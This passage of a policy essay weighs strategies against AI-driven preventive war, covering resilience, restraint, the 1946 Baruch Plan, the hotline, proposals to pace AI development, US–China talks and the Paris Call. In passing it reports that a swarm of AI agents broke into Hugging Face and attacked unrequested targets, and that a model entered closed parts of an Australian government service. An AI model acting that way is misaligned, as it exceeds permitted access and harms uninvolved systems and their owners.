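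Measures like these weaken blackmail. A government whose engineers can keep the electricity on after a cyber-attack has less reason to give in to a threat to cut it off. A country with no leading AI company can also take many of these measures. However, the United States may be moving in the wrong direction. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can protect it from the risks.

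The anonymous reviewer doubts that Rideout would be as cheap as claimed, because spreading out and duplicating data centres costs money and could slow innovation. But the benefits of resilience might eventually outweigh these costs. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) uses scenarios to explore how even a modest lead in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive advantage in a world where AI accidents are normal.

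A more serious objection is that a country could survive every attack and still fall hopelessly behind. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts two views of an early lead in AGI. In one, rivals imitate and invest until the lead erodes, as has happened with earlier technologies. In the other, the leader can use its position to entrench itself permanently. Riding out attacks makes good sense if the lead will erode, but it may only postpone defeat if the leader can entrench itself, unless countermeasures keep pace with the leader's weapons.

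### What each strategy asks of others

Either restraint or resilience can be enough to prevent an attack. In the earlier illustration, a government that stood to lose 100 and was 90 percent sure its rival would gain a decisive lead chose to attack, because the attack was worth 27 and the expected loss from a nuclear war was only 20. If the leader's promises lower the chance of exploitation from 60 to 40 percent, the attack is worth 18. If its defences instead lower the attack's chance of success from 50 to 35 percent, the attack is worth 18.9. Both values are below 20, so the government would not attack in either case.

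But if the rival holds back, it expects to lose 36 when the leader has made credible promises and 54 when the leader has only built defences. With defences alone, the rival is still as frightened as before and may look for a larger attack that would get through. Promises reduce that fear, provided the rival believes them.

Restraint requires the leader to give up some freedom of action and let outsiders check that it has done so. Rivals must stake their survival on that evidence, and other countries may have to hold deposits. Rideout leaves the leader free to act and requires nothing of its rivals, but many people at home would have to build resilience. Jackson's list of them includes individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government. Smaller countries would get no promise from the leader under Rideout, so they would have to protect themselves or rely on an ally.

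A leader could promise not to attack rivals' AI projects while also strengthening its own defences, as Mazarr proposes. But he also recommends hiding parts of the AI industry, and a believable promise of restraint may require proof that there are no hidden data centres. The anonymous reviewer points out that China might also see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Backup copies, spare equipment and air defences protect a data centre without concealing it, so a leader that wants its promises believed would do better to rely on those than on secrecy.

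## International control, from the Baruch Plan to the proposals of 2026

A leader can adopt restraint or resilience by itself. International control requires the leader's rivals to agree, but it could achieve more, because a capability that nobody holds alone is no use for blackmail and gives nobody a reason to attack first. The United States offered to put atomic energy under international control in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. In 2026 governments and AI companies made several proposals for AI, most of them far less ambitious.

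### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, led the committee that prepared the American position. Its advisers worked under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the bomb.

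The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, questions whether inspection would work if countries ran their own nuclear plants. The same plants can make fuel for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. The report proposes an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Any uranium mine outside the Authority would break the rules, so an inspector who found one would not have to work out what it was for.

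The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. If a government seized those on its soil, everyone would know at once, and other countries would have plants of their own. They would probably have about a year before the offender had many bombs. The report lists no penalties because it relies on this warning.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch insisted on changing it. On 14 June he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He wanted guaranteed punishment for any state that broke the rules, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The earlier report had also let the United States keep its bombs for a time, but had left the timetable open.

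Acheson thought that talk of punishment would ruin the plan's chances and add nothing to it, since punishing the Soviet Union would mean war whatever the voting rules. Baruch thought a treaty without penalties was worthless.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months. Only the United States had any, so it would have to disarm before states worked out a system of control. Each government would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay.

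On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet consent to take effect, and the Soviet Union never gave it.

### Who gives up what first

The two plans had a similar goal, and much of the dispute was about who would have to trust whom along the way. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The inspectors would also have learned the location of Soviet factories, which American bomber crews badly wanted to know. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs and had to trust that the Soviet Union, a secretive dictatorship, was not building any. Both governments faced the commitment problem, because each feared being weaker halfway through, when the other could break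 the agreement.

Breaking a deal into steps can make it easier for one side to go first. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 10 to each side, and whoever goes first loses 20 if the other refuses to follow. Going first makes sense only if the chance that the other will follow is above two in three. If the sides instead exchange concessions in ten equal steps, the one that goes first risks only 2 at a time, and a chance above one in six justifies starting.

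Atomic disarmament was hard to divide in this way. The Soviet Union could not make a factory's location secret again after revealing it. Even after complete disarmament, the United States could have rearmed first because its scientists would still have known how to make a bomb. An agreement on AI would have the same difficulty, since a company that deletes a model still has the people who built it.

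Many historians doubt that any version of the plan could have succeeded. Stalin had started his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and he did not want foreigners inspecting his country. But Baruch's terms made it easy for him to refuse.

### The hotline of 1963

Washington and Moscow had more success with a much smaller measure, a direct communications link. During the Cuban missile crisis, their messages took hours to send, decode and translate, and Khrushchev had his final offer read out on the radio to save time. The two governments agreed to set up the link in June 1963, and it opened that August. It carried typed text, because spoken words are easier to misunderstand and leaders might answer them too hastily.

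The hotline proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to help. The hotline still exists in a modernised form.

The hotline has lasted because neither side has to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, and each benefits from being understood, even by an enemy. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to warn each other about unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear explosion and about unidentified objects on missile-warning screens. These arrangements do not prevent deliberate blackmail, and a message helps only if someone answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

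### Proposals to slow down

Baruch wanted to control who had a dangerous technology, whereas most of the AI companies' proposals in 2026 aimed to control how fast AI improved. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to control it. They also argued that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

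The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The request is not binding, but it addresses a gap, because an agreement to slow down would mean little without a way to tell who was keeping it.

Two months later Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other is the break-in at Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

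1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

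Anthropic committed itself to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Like the Atomic Development Authority's proposed staff, they work inside the organisation and so see more than visiting inspectors would. But they can only observe and report, while the Authority would have run the plants itself.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed turning the idea into American law in November. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also set what he calls speed limits, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that a 14-day version already applies inside Anthropic. Amodei still considers a complete pause impossible and undesirable, partly because he does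 not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed the September essay. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were more mixed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but objected that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Rules written by the leading company might mainly protect its lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

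These suspicions are reasonable, but outside evaluators with real access would partly address them, because they would examine Anthropic too. Politics is the harder obstacle, because a new law would normally still need Trump's signature after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

Trump has so far preferred voluntary measures. In late September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei sees the accord as support for steps like his own.

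### What slowing down would do to the danger of war

A speed limit could reduce the danger of a preventive attack by making power shift more slowly, though it would not stop a company or government from using whatever lead it had. In the commitment problem example, state B attacks with an expected payoff of 2.0 because its chance of winning a war will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 within a year.

Suppose instead that B's chance falls to 0.3 after one year and to 0.1 after two. In the second year, A could expect 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.3 from fighting, so it could leave B as much as 1.7 of the remaining prize. With the first year's prize, B could get up to 2.7 in all, so a peaceful deal is possible, but only if B believes that A will share. If B expects A to offer only the 0.7 that B could expect from fighting in the second year, B expects 1.7 in all and prefers to attack now.

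Slowing down therefore makes promises of restraint easier to keep but cannot replace them. It helps only if the rival can see that the leader has slowed down. An American law enforced by American evaluators might satisfy American voters but leave the Chinese government unsure whether the United States had slowed down, especially in secret government projects.

The Toda Peace Institute raises a related objection to any plan that relies mainly on a coalition of democracies. It argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, control cannot stop at the coalition's borders. The institute wants a United Nations process on how to verify limits, and an international body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. This proposal is closer to the Acheson–Lilienthal idea, and it would face the same resistance from governments that do not want outsiders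 in their most secret facilities.

### The American–Chinese talks

Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The talks did not cover American chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. President Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced an agreement on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same two results as the White House, so both governments have at least confirmed them in public.

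The United States and China have settled few of the details. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. A week after the announcement, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Washington was still planning to propose the notification system. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before their release and how to keep humans in charge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary did not list those subjects.

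A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had still not announced who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In June an OpenAI model got into parts of an Australian government health-statistics service that were closed to the public. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network during a crisis, officials there might have assumed Washington had sent it.

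An alert channel could help in such a case, but the victim would have to believe the message. A government that had deliberately attacked a rival's network would have good reason to blame a runaway model. To be believed, a government making an honest report might have to hand over records of what the model did, which could reveal how the model works. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with small exchanges of technical information that give away nothing sensitive. These would at least let each side learn what an honest report looks like before a crisis.

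Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). The agreement he described goes further than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

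Even if both sides keep this promise, it would not prevent blackmail, because a human leader would make the threats. It could help prevent inadvertent escalation, but only if the human has enough time and information to disagree with the machine. A rival could not tell whether an officer had considered a recommendation for an hour or approved it in two seconds.

The two leaders also differed over how much to regulate AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

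### Paris and Manchester

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to gain a decisive lead, did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either, though the agreement includes two of the leading American companies.

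Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced on 30 November that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States and China, which gives the Compact wider reach than the Paris Call. But *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has also warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Britain may have to choose between securing American agreement and including terms that restrain the United States.

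| Proposal | Who has joined | How anyone would check | What a first mover could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Methods still to be developed | Anything |
| Amodei's plan | Anthropic, for the first step | Evaluators inside companies | Use the lead it has, though the lead might grow more slowly |
| White House accord | Trump and six AI companies | Internal controls and audits | Use its lead, especially if the government approves |
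| American–Chinese dialogue and channel | Both governments | No method announced | Make threats, and disguise sabotage as an accident |
| Shenzhen understanding | Both leaders, by Bessent's account | No method announced | Order an attack or a threat through a human |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Ignore it, if American or Chinese officials are in charge |
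| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Independent checks, if the final text keeps them | Unknown until there is a text |

### Whether mutual restraint can hold

None of these agreements has an enforcer, so each side would have to find it worthwhile to keep its word. In RAND's model of the race, both sides choose sabotage if they play only once. Expecting to play again can change that result, because a side that cheats can expect the other to stop cooperating.

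Suppose that in each round, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races while the other holds back gets 5, but both sides then race in every later round. If there is a 50 percent chance after each round that the contest continues, a side can expect 6 in total when both keep holding back (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on). A side that races first can also expect 6, with 5 now and an expected 1 from later rounds. If the chance of continuing is above 50 percent, holding back is better.

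The required chance rises to about 79 percent if cheating can go unnoticed for three rounds, because the cheater collects 5 in each of them before the other side responds. Quick detection therefore matters as much as good intentions, which supports the letter's emphasis on developing the tools first.

This logic fails when cheating can bring a decisive strategic advantage. If one side can win for good by cheating and collect 5 in every later round, the other cannot punish it, and cheating is the better choice however long the contest lasts. Mutual restraint is easiest to sustain while the next step in AI would bring a modest gain, and hardest just before a step that would bring a permanent one. An agreement that takes effect early, and catches cheats before they reach the decisive step, has a much better chance than one that governments put off until the danger is obvious.

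Better information can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that could cut back on safety to go faster, and found that the more the teams knew about each other's capabilities, the greater the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later found that sharing such information can raise or lower the risk.

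Revealing the gap between two developers can make a lopsided race safer and a close one much more dangerous, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the chance of disaster is 100 percent without safety precautions, and each tenth of a full set of precautions lowers it by ten percentage points but reduces a developer's lead by 0.1. If neither side knows the gap, each might take four tenths of the precautions, for a 60 percent chance of disaster. A leader that knows it is 0.6 ahead can take six tenths and still win against a rival that takes none, which lowers the chance to 40 percent. A leader that knows it is only 0.1 ahead can take just one tenth, which raises the chance to 90 percent.

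The model leaves out the possibility of preventive attack, which complicates the case for openness. Disclosing a wide lead may let the leader take more care, but the rival also learns that it is about to fall hopelessly behind and may attack before that happens. A government that discloses a large lead should therefore offer evidence of restraint at the same time. Reports of accidents are safer to share because they reveal less about who is ahead.

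### Whether slowing down would hand China the lead

The main objection in Washington to slowing down is that China would not slow down too. In a June speech, Bessent called China getting ahead America's biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Anthropic also thinks the United States must stay ahead. Its *2028* (2026), published four months before Amodei's first essay on pacing, warns that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for repression and to change the balance of power between countries.

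This worry has some force because the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones. A wait of two or three months before each new generation could use up much of that lead, and several waits might use up all of it.

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) replies that America's main advantage is its computing power, not these few months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a comparable Chinese one. Parrack estimates that the American company's research would therefore be about 1.9 times as fast if the two companies' models were equally good. On those figures, the American company could shift about 70 percent of its research computing to safety and security and still keep pace with the Chinese one.

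The United States has an even larger advantage in using AI. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China (8.5 units to 0.5). Even with equally good models, it could run many more AI workers and defenders.

Parrack adds that racing is slower than it looks, because OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A lead is also worth little if China can steal it, and slower progress would give companies time to improve their security.

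Parrack's argument is a strong answer to the claim that any slowdown forfeits the lead, but its estimate of research speed is rough. A better algorithm could also do more for China than extra chips do for the United States, as DeepSeek's cheap model R1 suggested in 2025. Parrack assumes that slowing down makes AI safer, and considers only whether America can do it without losing its lead. Above all, the argument depends on the gap in computing power lasting. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind, but if he is wrong, each month of delay would shrink America's lead more than Parrack allows for.

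If Parrack is right, a slowdown would also do little to reduce China's fear of American dominance, because the United States would still have 17 times as much computing power to use. Amodei's plan keeps the export controls that maintain this gap, and the Commerce Department tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Like Baruch, American supporters of pacing are asking a rival to accept limits while the United States keeps its main advantage. However, China is much closer to matching the United States in AI than Stalin was to having a bomb when Baruch spoke.

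Some researchers propose that the United States give up that advantage through an international agreement forbidding superintelligence until people can build it safely. They admit that the agreement would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, end the American technological lead and risk leaking secrets through inspections. It would address China's fears more directly than pacing does, but for the same reason it is much harder to imagine Washington signing it.
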